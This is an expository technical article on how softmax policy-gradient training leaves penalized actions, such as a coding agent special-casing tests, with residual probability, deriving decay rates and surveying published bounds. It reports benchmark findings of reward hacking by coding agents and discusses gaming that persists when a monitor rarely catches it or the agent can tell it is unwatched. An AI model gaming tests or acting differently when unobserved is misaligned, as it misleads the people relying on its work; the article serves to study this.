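# Why penalized actions keep some probability in softmax policies trained by policy gradient

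## Softmax policies, dominated actions and the claim that training removes them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act, scoring each action with a number called a reward, and adjusting the agent so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action. Large language models and many smaller systems use a *softmax policy*, which computes one number per action, exponentiates the numbers, and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. *Policy-gradient* training changes the numbers in small steps, each in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

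A softmax policy gives every action a probability above zero, including the actions that training penalizes. Training makes a penalized action rare, but its probability falls more slowly as the action becomes rarer. The probability that remains when training stops depends on the training method and on how long training lasts. This remaining probability matters in practice because cheating on a task is one kind of penalized action, and a released model may have millions of chances to cheat.

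### A coding agent with two options

A coding agent is a language model that edits a software project and runs programs in it. Given a bug report and a set of automated tests, it can *solve* the task by writing code that fixes the bug in general, or it can *special-case* the tests by writing code that works for the tested inputs and little else. The tests pass either way. Special-casing is a form of *gaming*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Most of the literature calls this reward hacking. Anthropic (2025) evaluated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for such behaviour. The models' system card, as quoted by Taucher (2025) on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, gives special-casing and hard-coding as examples. In hard-coding, the program simply outputs the expected values.

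Coding agents still engage in reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a written specification and visible tests that exercise each feature separately, then scored them on held-out tests that combine the features. An agent that had built what the specification describes should pass both sets. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones, and the gap was wider for smaller models. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems in which it is easy to hard-code answers or edit the test files, found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither result shows whether the agents' training had penalized or rewarded the behaviour, and the two cases need different explanations.

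Suppose the developers penalize special-casing by giving it a reward of 0, while solving gets a reward of 1. The difference between these rewards is the *reward gap*, Δ, which is 1 here.

### Logits, advantage and the policy gradient

The number that the model attaches to an action before the softmax is the action's *logit*, written θ(a). The probability of action a is

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b)),

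where the sum runs over all available actions b. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. With two actions the odds of one against the other are the exponential of the difference.

*Expected reward*, J, is the average of the actions' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If the coding agent special-cases with probability p, then J = 1 − pΔ. An action's *advantage* is its reward minus J. At p = 0.2 the expected reward is 0.8, so the advantage is +0.2 for solving and −0.8 for special-casing.

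To find the policy gradient, raise one logit θ(a) slightly. The probability of a goes up at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and the probability of every other action b goes down at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use for this single-decision case:

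∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) · (r(a) − J).

Each update adds this quantity, multiplied by a *step size* η, to the logit. At p = 0.2, the gradient is −0.16 for special-casing and +0.16 for solving. A step size of 0.4 widens the difference between the logits by 0.128, and p drops from 0.20 to about 0.18. At p = 0.001, the penalty is the same size, but the gradient is only about −0.001 because the formula multiplies the advantage by the action's probability.

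Real tasks involve many decisions in a row. For a language model, the situation, or *state*, is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy then has a softmax for each state, and an action's advantage is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it minus the total it can expect from that state on average. Mei and colleagues' general formula has one more factor, how often the policy visits the state, so a state that training never visits contributes nothing to the gradient.

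### Strict and weak dominance

The idea that learning should remove bad actions predates language models, and its vocabulary comes from game theory. In *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) call a strategy *dominated* if one fixed alternative gives a strictly higher payoff whatever the other players do. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if the alternative never gives a lower payoff but gives a strictly higher one only in some cases. For the coding agent, circumstances take the place of the other players: which task arrives, what the tests cover, and whether a monitor (a person or program that reviews the agent's work) notices the trick.

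Suppose solving the task always earns 1, and special-casing earns 0 when the monitor notices it. Solving strictly dominates special-casing if unnoticed special-casing earns 0.5, but only weakly dominates it if unnoticed special-casing earns 1. On a task too hard for the agent to solve, there may be no dominance, because the real alternative to special-casing is an honest failure, which earns 0 in many training set-ups.

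When an action is only weakly dominated, training can push against it weakly or not at all. If the monitor catches one special-cased solution in a hundred and the agent can't tell when, special-casing gets an average reward of 0.99. The reward gap is then 0.01 instead of 1, and the gradient against special-casing is a hundred times weaker. If the agent can tell when nobody is checking and has separate logits for that situation, both actions get a reward of 1 there. Both advantages are then zero, and training leaves the probability of special-casing in that situation at its initial value.

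Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also prove a stronger result for strictly dominated strategies than for weakly dominated ones. Under the learning rules they study, every strictly dominated strategy becomes *extinct*, meaning that its probability tends to zero as time goes to infinity. A weakly dominated strategy either becomes extinct, or every opposing play against which it does worse than the strategy dominating it becomes extinct. Unlike softmax policy gradient, these rules use each action's full payoff however rarely the agent takes it, so their speeds of extinction do not carry over to softmax policy gradient.

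Strict dominance is an especially demanding assumption for coding agents. As *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out, tests can verify that a patch passes but not how the agent obtained it, so an agent can earn the reward by retrieving the original fix, modifying the tests or overfitting to the visible ones. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such a case, in which agents working on repository repairs downloaded upstream files that already contained the fix. Training can reinforce this behavior if nothing penalizes it. The developers' countermeasures included preparing the environments, screening them adversarially and auditing throughout training.

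### The dominance argument

Now grant the premise in full. Special-casing earns strictly less than solving in every circumstance, training follows the exact gradient, and every action in every state has its own logit. The argument that training removes gaming then has three steps:

1. The policy with the highest expected reward never games.
2. Training approaches that policy.
3. Therefore the trained model does not game.

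Step 1 holds because, if a policy special-cases with probability p above zero, moving that probability to solving raises expected reward by pΔ, so no policy that special-cases can be the best one. But the step covers only the behaviour that training penalizes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. A developer who has penalized special-casing therefore cannot infer from that alone that every further gain in reward is a gain in honest work, though the theorem does not imply that the best policy under the stand-in reward is a bad one. Some researchers try to secure step 1 through the design of training. The method in *MONA* (2025) limits how far ahead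 training optimizes, to reduce multi-step gaming even where the overseer cannot detect it.

A theorem supports step 2. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that softmax policy gradient converges to the optimal policy in the limit, given exact gradients, a separate logit for each state-action pair, and a starting distribution that gives every state nonzero probability. Mei and colleagues later showed that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

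Step 3 does not follow, because the first two steps show only that the policy gets ever closer to one that never games, and a softmax policy can keep getting closer forever without reaching it.

### Why finite logits exclude zero

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so the softmax formula has a positive numerator and a finite denominator, and every action gets a probability above zero. Each training step changes the logits by a finite amount, so they are still finite after any number of steps. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm note that the softmax reaches only the interior of the set of probability distributions, while the distributions that give some action zero probability all lie on the boundary. Agarwal and colleagues make the same observation about the optimal policy, which training attains only by sending the logits to infinity. Expected reward in the coding example can get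 arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal it.

How near depends on the logit difference between solving and special-casing:

| Logit difference | Odds of special-casing | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 to 150 | 0.67% | 0.9933 |
| 10 | about 1 to 22,000 | 0.0045% | 0.99995 |
| 14 | about 1 to 1.2 million | 0.00008% | 0.9999992 |

Cutting the odds by another factor of ten takes about 2.3 more units of logit difference, whatever the starting odds. In single precision, a computer rounds the exponential to zero only when the difference exceeds about 100. A language model writes code one token at a time, so the probability of a whole special-cased solution is a product of token probabilities. If the model samples from the unmodified softmax, every factor is positive, and so the product is too.

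A weaker version of step 3 holds. If training has brought expected reward to within ε of the maximum, then pΔ is at most ε, so the probability p of special-casing is at most ε/Δ. With a reward gap Δ of 1, a shortfall of 0.001 limits special-casing to at most one episode in a thousand. With a gap of 0.01, as with the one-in-a-hundred monitor, the same shortfall allows it in up to one episode in ten.

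Careful published versions of the dominance argument take this weaker form. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. They propose to train the agent through debate, a game in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who is rewarded. Their case allows for errors and needs four claims: training has come close to the game's equilibrium; near equilibrium, the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases; continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a bound ε; and the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that rate. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument from the sketch. It still lacks, among other things, evidence that the model is not avoiding well-rewarded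 strategies during training.

### Zero, speed and consequences

An unmodified softmax with finite logits gives every action, including a penalized one, a probability above zero. This follows from algebra, so experiments cannot overturn it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes penalties on detected gaming that cut its rate from between 70 and 100 percent to 0 percent in two test environments, one for medical chat and one for writing biographies. That is strong evidence that penalties can work, but a finite sample would usually also contain no gaming if its probability were one in a million.

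It is harder to determine how fast the probability falls, and several kinds of evidence are relevant. Exact theory gives rates for idealized training, and theory with sampled data covers agents that learn only from the actions they take. Comparisons of algorithms show how much of the slowness is specific to policy gradient. Controlled experiments are also needed because the logits in a neural network share parameters, so an update in one state changes the probabilities in others, including for inputs that never appeared in training.

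Whether the remaining probability matters in use depends on how many episodes the model goes through, how much harm one bad episode can do, and how soon someone notices. These facts lie outside the training run, so the relevant evidence comes from statistical forecasting and observation of released models. Buhl and colleagues define the condition fairly precisely, calling a deployment low-stakes when the most harm a single decision can do, multiplied by the delay before retraining can correct the system, is small relative to the total value at stake. A coding agent whose work is reviewed before release may meet that condition even with a rate of gaming that would be intolerable in an agent whose first mistake cannot be undone.

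## How fast the probability falls when the gradient is exact

A training program has the *exact gradient* when it computes the gradient from every action's true reward and current probability, instead of estimating it from the actions the agent tries. Language models have far too many possible outputs to be trained this way. But studying the exact case rules out unlucky sampling and noisy rewards, so if a penalized action's probability still falls slowly, the cause is the softmax and the update rule.

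### Where the slowness comes from

The gradient for an action's logit is π(a) · (r(a) − J), the action's probability times its advantage. The probability appears because the gradient measures how much expected reward changes when the logit moves a little. If the coding agent special-cases one task in a million, halving that rate raises expected reward by only half a millionth of the reward gap, so the gradient is tiny. A penalty ten times as large makes the gradient ten times as large, which is still small.

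The fall in probability from a given change in the logit is also proportional to the probability. Lowering a rare action's logit by 0.1 cuts its probability by about 10 percent of its current value. If this were the only factor, each update would lower the logit by the same amount and the probability would fall exponentially. But the change in the logit is itself proportional to the probability, so the fall per update is proportional to the probability squared. Each update therefore removes a smaller fraction of the probability than the last.

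### The two-action case

This calculation is derived from the gradient formula and is not a published theorem. Let p be the probability of special-casing, Δ the reward gap and η the step size. Expected reward is pΔ below the maximum, so solving has an advantage of pΔ and special-casing has an advantage of −(1−p)Δ. Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives the gradient with respect to that action's logit, which is p(1−p)Δ for solving and −p(1−p)Δ for special-casing. One update therefore widens the difference between the two logits by 2ηΔp(1−p).

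As that difference grows, p falls at the rate p(1−p). If the steps are small enough to treat training as a continuous process, with t counting the updates, then

dp/dt = −2ηΔ p²(1−p)².

Once p is small, the factor (1−p)² is close to 1, and the reciprocal of p is easier to follow than p itself. It grows by a constant 2ηΔ per update:

1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) + 2ηΔt.

After long training the starting value stops mattering, and p approaches 1/(2ηΔt).

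The full equation also has an exact solution. If training starts from even odds, the logit difference x satisfies x + sinh x = ηΔt, where sinh x = (exp(x) − exp(−x))/2. The table uses this solution with ηΔ = 0.1, for instance a reward gap of 1 and a step size of 0.1.

| Probability of special-casing | Updates from even odds | Widening of the logit difference per update at that point |
|---|---|---|
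| 10% | 66 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 540 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 5,060 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01% | 50,100 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001% | 500,100 | 0.000002 |
| 0.0001% | 5,000,100 | 0.0000002 |

After 100,000 updates, the agent still special-cases about 5 tasks in 100,000. Reducing that rate to one in a million takes about 5 million updates in total, and the last tenfold drop takes 90% of them.

The *residual probability* of a penalized action is the probability it still has when training stops. The formula for 1/p shows when the residual probability depends on the starting probability. An agent that begins by special-casing one task in ten is only 66 updates ahead of one that begins at even odds, and after 100,000 updates their probabilities are almost the same. But if an action starts at one in a million, 5 million updates only halve its probability. In the two-action case, an action that starts with a probability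 much lower than 1/(2ηΔt) therefore has a residual probability close to its starting one.

### What a larger penalty buys

The solution depends on step size, reward gap and number of updates only through their product, ηΔt. Doubling the penalty therefore has the same effect as doubling the length of training. It halves the residual probability and adds about 0.69 to the final logit difference, but the probability still decays as 1/t.

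The probability falls more slowly when the penalty is weak. With the monitor that catches one special-cased solution in a hundred, the reward gap is 0.01 instead of 1. After the same 100,000 updates, the agent special-cases about 0.5 percent of tasks, a hundred times as many as under the full penalty.

The frequency of a task affects the rate in the same way. Suppose that one kind of task makes up a thousandth of the training tasks and has its own logits. Its gradient is then a thousandth of what it would be if every task were of that kind, so 100,000 updates change its logits about as much as 100 updates would in that case. If the agent starts out special-casing half of these rare tasks, it still special-cases about 6 percent of them after the 100,000 updates, when it has almost stopped special-casing the common ones. This would barely affect an average over all tasks. In a neural network,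 shared parameters can make the difference between rare and common tasks smaller or larger.

The reward that the agent loses by special-casing, pΔ, approaches 1/(2ηt) however large the gap Δ is, because p becomes inversely proportional to Δ late in training. At that stage, a developer who watches only the average reward would see nearly the same shortfall under a harsh penalty as under a mild one.

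The halving rule assumes small steps. At ηΔ = 20, the first update from even odds widens the logit difference by 10, and the probability of special-casing drops to about 4.5 in 100,000. From there, the fall is slow again, taking about 550 updates to halve the probability and about 5,000 to cut it tenfold. The large step is safe here because there are only two actions and the gradient is exact, so every update favours solving. With a third action, a huge step can move most of the probability to the second-best action.

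### More than two actions

Now let there be K actions, one of them best, and let Δ_a be the reward gap of action a. The calculation is again a direct one, and it applies near a *corner*, a policy that puts almost all its probability on one action. Near the best action's corner, expected reward is close to the best reward, so every other action has an advantage of about −Δ_a. Each update lowers that action's logit by ηπ(a)Δ_a. It also raises the best action's logit by about ηS, where S is the total shortfall in expected reward, the sum of π(b)Δ_b over all the inferior actions. Both changes make action a rarer relative to the best one:

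(1/π(a)) · dπ(a)/dt ≈ −η(π(a)Δ_a + S).

Suppose each probability eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, so that π(a) = c_a/(ηt) for some constant c_a. Substituting this gives c_aΔ_a + Σ_b c_bΔ_b = 1 for every inferior action a. The sum over b is the same whichever action is in question, so c_aΔ_a must be the same number for all of them. There are K−1 inferior actions, which means that K times this number equals 1. The result is

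π(a) ≈ 1/(KΔ_a ηt) and S ≈ (K−1)/(Kηt).

With K = 2, this is the earlier formula. Every inferior action eventually reduces expected reward by the same amount, so an action with a tenth of the penalty is ten times as likely.

Training may take an extremely long time to reach this pattern. Suppose the coding agent has a third option, a sloppy but honest fix that earns 0.5, while solving earns 1 and special-casing earns 0. Solving and the sloppy fix start out about equally likely, special-casing starts at a probability of 1 in 44,000, and the step size is 0.1. After 100,000 updates, the formula gives special-casing a probability of 1 in 30,000, which is higher than where it started. Its actual probability is about 1 in 2.2 million.

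Almost all of that fifty-fold drop comes from the rise in solving's logit as training suppresses the sloppy fix, which makes every other action less likely. The penalty on special-casing contributes very little, having moved that action's logit by less than 0.01. If solving were the only alternative, the same number of updates would have lowered special-casing's probability only from 1 in 44,000 to 1 in 64,000. Doubling the penalty on special-casing would lower its probability by less than 2 percent after 100,000 updates, and by well under half even after 100 million. The rule that doubling the penalty halves the residual probability holds for actions common enough that the penalty has substantially lowered their own logits.

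More actions make the approach even slower. Near the corner, exp(−θ(a)) grows at a rate proportional to Δ_a times a factor shared by all the inferior actions. The formula becomes accurate once this growth is much larger than the starting values. But the shared part of the growth increases only as t to the power 1/K, so the formula's error shrinks about as slowly unless the actions have equal gaps and equal starting values. For a language model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, no training run will come near the limit that the K-action formula describes.

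### The published bounds

Mei and colleagues' basic theorem on the 1/t rate for the shortfall S covers a single decision with exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, one best action and a step size of 2/5. After t updates, S is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. (The printed theorem has 1 in place of 5, but the proof gives 5.) If all actions start equally likely, the best action's probability never falls below its initial 1/K, and the bound becomes 5K²/t. After a bad start, c can be very small, and the bound then allows a very long delay before S becomes small.

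The proof rests on a *Łojasiewicz inequality*, which prevents the gradient from vanishing while the shortfall S is still large. Here, the gradient's length is at least the best action's probability times S. The expected reward also curves gently enough that an update with the paper's step size raises it by at least a fifth of the gradient's squared length. Each update therefore reduces S by at least c²S²/5, where c is a positive lower bound on the best action's probability throughout training. This means 1/S grows by at least c²/5 per update, so S falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates t.

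Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound on the shortfall. The gradient's length is at most √2/Δ times the shortfall, where Δ is now the gap between the best and second-best actions, and this limits the gain from each update. For any step sizes up to 1 and large enough t, the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), so this update rule cannot converge faster than 1/t, apart from constants. Adding an entropy bonus, or using step sizes that grow as the gradient shrinks, can give a faster rate.

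The bounds are consistent with the direct calculation, though far apart. For two actions with a reward gap of 1, equal starting probabilities, a step size of 2/5 and 100,000 updates, the calculation gives the worse action a final probability of about 12.5 in a million. The upper bound is 200 in a million, and the lower bound, if 100,000 updates are enough for it to apply, is 1.7 in a million.

With more than two actions, the lower bound sets a minimum only for the total shortfall, which can come from any inferior action. In the three-action example, the shortfall after 100,000 updates is about 5 in 100,000, and special-casing accounts for less than a hundredth of it. The sloppy fix alone would satisfy the theorem. The softmax keeps the probability of special-casing above zero, but the theorem sets no minimum for that probability at any particular time.

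Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, gives a shorter proof of the continuous-time upper bound that also allows a closer check on the K-action formula. He shows that the shortfall S declines at a rate of at least ηS² times the square of the best action's probability. Using that probability's initial value, 1/K, gives a shortfall of at most about K²/(ηt). Walton calls this dependence on K very pessimistic, since the best action's probability tends to 1. With 1 in place of 1/K, the bound becomes 1/(ηt), just above the calculated (K−1)/(Kηt). His unsimplified expression for the decline gives the calculated constant exactly if all the inferior actions contribute equally to the shortfall.

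The same note solves the equation dp/dt = −αΔp² for a different algorithm, which adjusts probabilities directly. With α = 2η, this is the two-action equation for small p, and the solution has the same form as the one above.

### The gap in the lower bound

Because of its factor Δ², the lower bound would give the wrong direction for the penalty's effect if it were read as an estimate. For two actions the shortfall is pΔ, so the theorem implies that p is at least Δ/(6t), which increases with the penalty, whereas the calculated residual, 1/(2ηΔt), decreases as the penalty grows. The two results are consistent because the first is only a lower limit on p, while the second is an estimate of it.

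Mei and colleagues describe the dependence on Δ as unavoidable near the optimum. A few lines of algebra suggest that it isn't. The gradient for action a is π(a)(S − Δ_a), with a gap of zero for the best action. Squaring these terms and adding them up gives

S² Σπ(a)² − 2S Σπ(a)²Δ_a + Σπ(a)²Δ_a².

The first term is at most S² because the squared probabilities add up to at most 1. The second is never positive. The third is at most the square of Σπ(a)Δ_a, which is also S². The gradient's length is therefore at most √2 · S, whatever the gaps, and the rest of the proof then gives a lower bound of 1/(6t) on S. For two actions, S is pΔ, so p is at least 1/(6Δt). This bound falls as the penalty rises, just as the calculated residual does.

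### Any constant step size

Liu, Li and Wei (2024) have published a lower bound without the gap. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* studies exact policy gradient in tasks with many states and proves upper and lower bounds proportional to 1/t for every constant step size, however large. Earlier proofs needed small steps because they relied on the limited curvature of expected reward. Liu and colleagues instead directly measure how much each update improves the policy in each state.

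For a single decision with one best action, their upper bound on the shortfall is K(1 + 1/η)/(κ²t), where κ plays the same role as c above. Raising the step size from 0.1 to 1 cuts the factor in brackets from 11 to 2, but no further increase can bring it below 1. Their lower bound holds only after enough updates, and its constant shrinks roughly as exp(−2η) when the step size is large. It is therefore consistent with the example with ηΔ = 20, where a single update did what would have taken about 100,000 small steps. A large constant step size can make the shortfall much smaller before the slow decline begins, but the decline is still proportional to 1/t.

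For tasks with many decisions in a row, the constants matter more than the rate. The theorems use a *discount factor* γ, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, the lower bound of Mei and colleagues contains the factor (1−γ)⁵, or one ten-billionth, and their upper bound contains 1/(1−γ)⁶, or a trillion. Both bounds are proportional to 1/t, but they are more than twenty-two orders of magnitude apart. For large enough step sizes, Liu and colleagues reduce the factor in the upper bound from a trillion to a million, and their bound depends on the number of actions rather than the number of states. These bounds could not be used to predict the residual probability of gaming in a realistic agent, but they do rule out exponential decay of the total shortfall under a constant step size.

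Some recent work has tightened the constants for *regret*, the total reward lost during training. When the shortfall shrinks as 1/t, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of updates T. In the two-action example with ηΔ = 0.1, an agent running one episode per update would special-case about 31 times in the first thousand episodes and about 23 times in the next 99,000.

The bounds by Mei and colleagues and by Walton multiply log T by K², up to constants. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lowers this factor to (K−1)/η in a continuous-time model with noisy rewards, if the step size is small enough relative to the reward gaps. The direct calculation for exact gradients gives (K−1)/(Kη) in the long run, which is lower by a factor of K, though the comparison is loose because the other bound also covers noise. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy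 Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proves a bound proportional to K log K · log T/η for ordinary updates from sampled actions, again only for small step sizes.

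## What changes when training sees only sampled actions

In practice, training uses only the programs that the coding agent writes. The tests and the monitor score each program, and training adjusts the logits using that score. Because the programs are sampled from the policy being trained (*on-policy sampling*), an action that becomes rare in the policy also becomes rare in the data.

### The update from one sampled action

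The basic method is called *REINFORCE*. Suppose the agent draws action c and receives reward R. Training subtracts a *baseline* B, a number that does not depend on the action drawn and is often an average of past rewards. It then changes the logits as follows:

- drawn action: θ(c) increases by η(1 − π(c))(R − B)
- every other action o: θ(o) decreases by ηπ(o)(R − B)

The change in each logit, averaged over the actions the agent might draw, is ηπ(a)(r(a) − J), the same step the exact gradient would take. The baseline affects how much the logits change after each individual draw, but not the average change.

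With B equal to the expected reward J, the factor R − B is the drawn action's advantage A. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the length of the whole update, treated as a vector with one entry per logit:

η|A| · √(1 − 2π(c) + C),

where C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all actions. Take the coding agent with a step size and reward gap such that ηΔ = 0.1, at a point where it special-cases one task in a million. C is then almost 1. If the agent happens to special-case, the square root is about √2 and the update has length 0.14. If it solves the task, both the advantage and the square root are around a millionth of that size, and the length is about 10⁻¹³.

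Li is right that a rarely chosen action receives a large update when it is sampled, which makes for rapid learning from surprising experiences. But the formula doesn't account for how long it takes to sample such an action.

### Counting the draws

With two actions, one draw of special-casing widens the difference between the logits by 2ηΔ(1−p)². In the example, this is close to 0.2 whether the agent special-cases one task in a thousand or one in a million, and it cuts the odds of special-casing by about 18 percent. But the agent makes such a draw only with probability p, so at one in a million the average widening per episode is 0.0000002, the same as under the exact gradient.

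Reducing the odds of special-casing from even to one in a million means widening the logit difference by 13.8. At 0.2 per draw, that takes 69 such draws, though the expected number is nearer 74 because the earliest draws move the logits less. Collecting them takes about 5 million episodes, because each draw makes the average wait for the next one 22 percent longer. The standard deviation of the total is around 1.5 million episodes, mostly from the last few waits.

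The expected number of draws over T episodes grows roughly as log T/(2ηΔ), and the total loss under the exact gradient also grows logarithmically. In the example, training ten times as long adds about 11.5 draws.

A step size ten times as large would need only 7 draws and about 500,000 episodes, but the penalty still takes effect only when the agent samples special-casing. If special-casing starts at a probability of one in a million and training lasts 100,000 episodes, there is a 90 percent chance that the agent never special-cases during training. In those runs the penalty is never applied, so neither making it harsher nor increasing the step size would strengthen its effect.

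This account assumes a good baseline. Without one, and with rewards of 1 for solving and 0 for special-casing, sampling special-casing changes nothing, because training multiplies the update by the reward. Each sampled solve widens the logit difference by 2ηp. The average change is the same as before, so special-casing becomes rarer at the usual pace even in a run that never samples it. But without a baseline, training raises the probability of any sampled action with a positive reward, even if another action is better. Sampled training can therefore go wrong in a way that exact training cannot.

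### How rare the penalized action can become

Sampling adds randomness, so some runs might drive special-casing far below the average. For two actions, a step in a proof by Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, limits how often this can happen. They assume rewards between −1 and 1 and a start at even odds. After T updates, the average odds in favour of the better action are then at most

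1 + 2(ηΔ + η²C_η)T,

where C_η is close to 1 for small step sizes and never more than exp(2η). The inequality holds for every constant step size.

With a step size of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 and 100,000 updates, the limit on the average odds against special-casing is about 22,000 to 1. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 100 times its average at most 1 percent of the time, so at most one run in a hundred can end with special-casing rarer than about 1 in 2.2 million. The paper uses its own inequality for another purpose, but applied this way it gives a minimum probability for the penalized action after a given number of updates in nearly every run.

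*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* gives a weaker limit for more than two actions. If all logits start at zero, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is at most 1/2, the chance that a given action's logit ever falls below −log(n/δ) within n updates is at most δ. For example, over a million updates, a given logit has at least a 99 percent chance of staying above −18.4. But when there are many inferior actions, the best action's logit can rise much further above zero than 18.4, so the minimum probability this limit implies soon becomes too small to matter.

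Baudry and colleagues also bound the number of bad draws. For two actions and a small enough step size, the total reward lost over T updates is at most

log(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η) + Δ/(2η(Δ − ηC_η)).

In the same example, this bound allows at most 59 episodes of special-casing in 100,000. The direct calculation gives about 54, and few bounds in this literature are that close.

### Convergence with a constant step size

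The theorems for any number of actions concern the *stochastic bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly faces the same decision and receives random rewards. Until recently, the proofs required the step size to shrink during training so that the noise in the sampled updates would vanish. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, showed that the noise vanishes without a shrinking step size. Near a corner, where one action has almost all the probability, the average squared length of the update is at most proportional to the probability of drawing any other action. In the coding example with a good baseline, the large updates become rare but don't get smaller.

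They assume bounded rewards and no two actions with the same mean reward. Their step size is Δ²/(40K^{3/2}R³), where K is the number of actions, R bounds the size of the rewards and Δ is now the smallest difference between any two actions' means. With that step size, the expected shortfall after t updates is at most C/t, where

C = 80K^{3/2}R³/(Δ² · E[c²])

and c is the lowest probability the best action has at any time in the run. They also confirmed the 1/t pattern in simulations with ten actions and two million updates.

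The bound's constant is large, however. For two actions with rewards of 0 and 1 and equal starting probabilities, the step size is 0.0088 and the bound is at best 905/t. After 100,000 updates it allows 0.9 percent special-casing, about sixteen times what the exact-gradient formula gives at the same step size. If the reward gap is 0.01, as with the monitor that catches one special-cased solution in a hundred, the bound is uninformative until about 905 million updates, because before then it exceeds the most reward the agent could lose.

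Baudry and colleagues also point out a potential flaw in the proof that total loss is logarithmic, and they offer a fix for two actions. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* describes the flaw as small and says a corrected proof would probably give some power of the logarithm instead. That would make little practical difference, but the claim of logarithmic loss for more than two actions should rest on the later proofs.

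*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction on the step size. Under the same no-ties assumption, the best action's probability tends to 1 for any constant step size, with probability 1 over runs. An early step in the proof shows that the agent draws at least two different actions infinitely often, which bears directly on penalized actions.

With two actions, training that ran forever would keep producing the behaviour it penalizes, at longer and longer intervals. To see why, suppose the agent at some point stopped special-casing for good. Then the probabilities of special-casing over all later episodes would have a finite sum, so the logits would move only a finite distance. Both actions' probabilities would therefore stay above some positive number, and the agent would special-case again, which contradicts the assumption.

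The theorem gives a rate only for the average shortfall. That rate holds up to an unspecified constant, and only after an unspecified time that could be longer than any real training run.

### When training settles on the worse action

Suppose solving earns +1 or −1 at random, with a mean of 0.1, while special-casing always earns 0. Solving is better on average, but without a baseline, every failed attempt lowers solving's logit, and a run of early failures can make solving so rare that the agent never tries it again.

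Baudry and colleagues use this kind of problem to prove a lower bound. With two actions, the critical step size is ½ log((1+Δ)/(1−Δ)), which is about 0.1 here, almost equal to the reward gap. Below a threshold close to the gap, the total loss grows with the logarithm of T on every two-action problem with bounded rewards. Above the critical step size, the loss on this problem grows like a power of T, and at a step size of 0.2 it grows at least about as fast as the square root of T. The proof uses runs in which bad luck pushes the better action's probability below 1/(2T). After that, the agent has a more than even chance of never drawing that action again during training. If it never does, it normally special-cases, and no later draw reveals the mistake.

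A developer usually doesn't know the reward gap in advance. For two actions, the same paper shows that a step size of √(log T/T) keeps the loss to roughly √(T log T) whatever the gap is. With K > 2 actions, a constant step size must also shrink in proportion to 1/K for the loss to stay logarithmic on every problem.

In simulations reported in *Small steps no more*, larger step sizes brought successful runs closer to the best action but left some runs far from it. The problem had four actions with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, for which the 2023 theorem would require a step size below 0.00007. The simulations used step sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten runs of a million updates each. At 1 and 10, every run reduced the shortfall to about one in a million or less. At 1,000, the successful runs reached shortfalls around 10⁻⁸⁷, but three of the ten runs were still far from the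 best action at the end, as was one of ten at a step size of 100.

With small steps, every run ends with a similar small chance of taking the penalized action in each episode. With very large steps, most runs practically eliminate that action, but a few adopt an inferior action almost exclusively. The residual probability averaged over runs doesn't show this difference, and a developer who trains only one model gets the outcome of a single run, which may be far from the average.

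Even modest steps can be too large when two actions are nearly equal and the rest are much worse. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, constructs such a case in a continuous-time model of sampled training. At first, the best two actions both gain probability as training suppresses the others, but noise gives one of them an early lead, which then grows. By the time the bad actions have become rare, one of the best two has nearly all the probability, and it may be the worse one. Unless the step size is at most of the order of the squared gap between the best two actions, the expected loss grows in proportion to the length of training.

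This resembles the case of the rarely vigilant monitor. If solving averages 1, special-casing averages 0.99 and most other programs earn nothing, the step size may have to be on the order of 0.0001 to keep training from choosing arbitrarily between solving and special-casing. The analogy is loose, because the theorem does not specify its constants and requires the number of actions to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of training length divided by the gap. Lattimore believes that three actions would not be enough.

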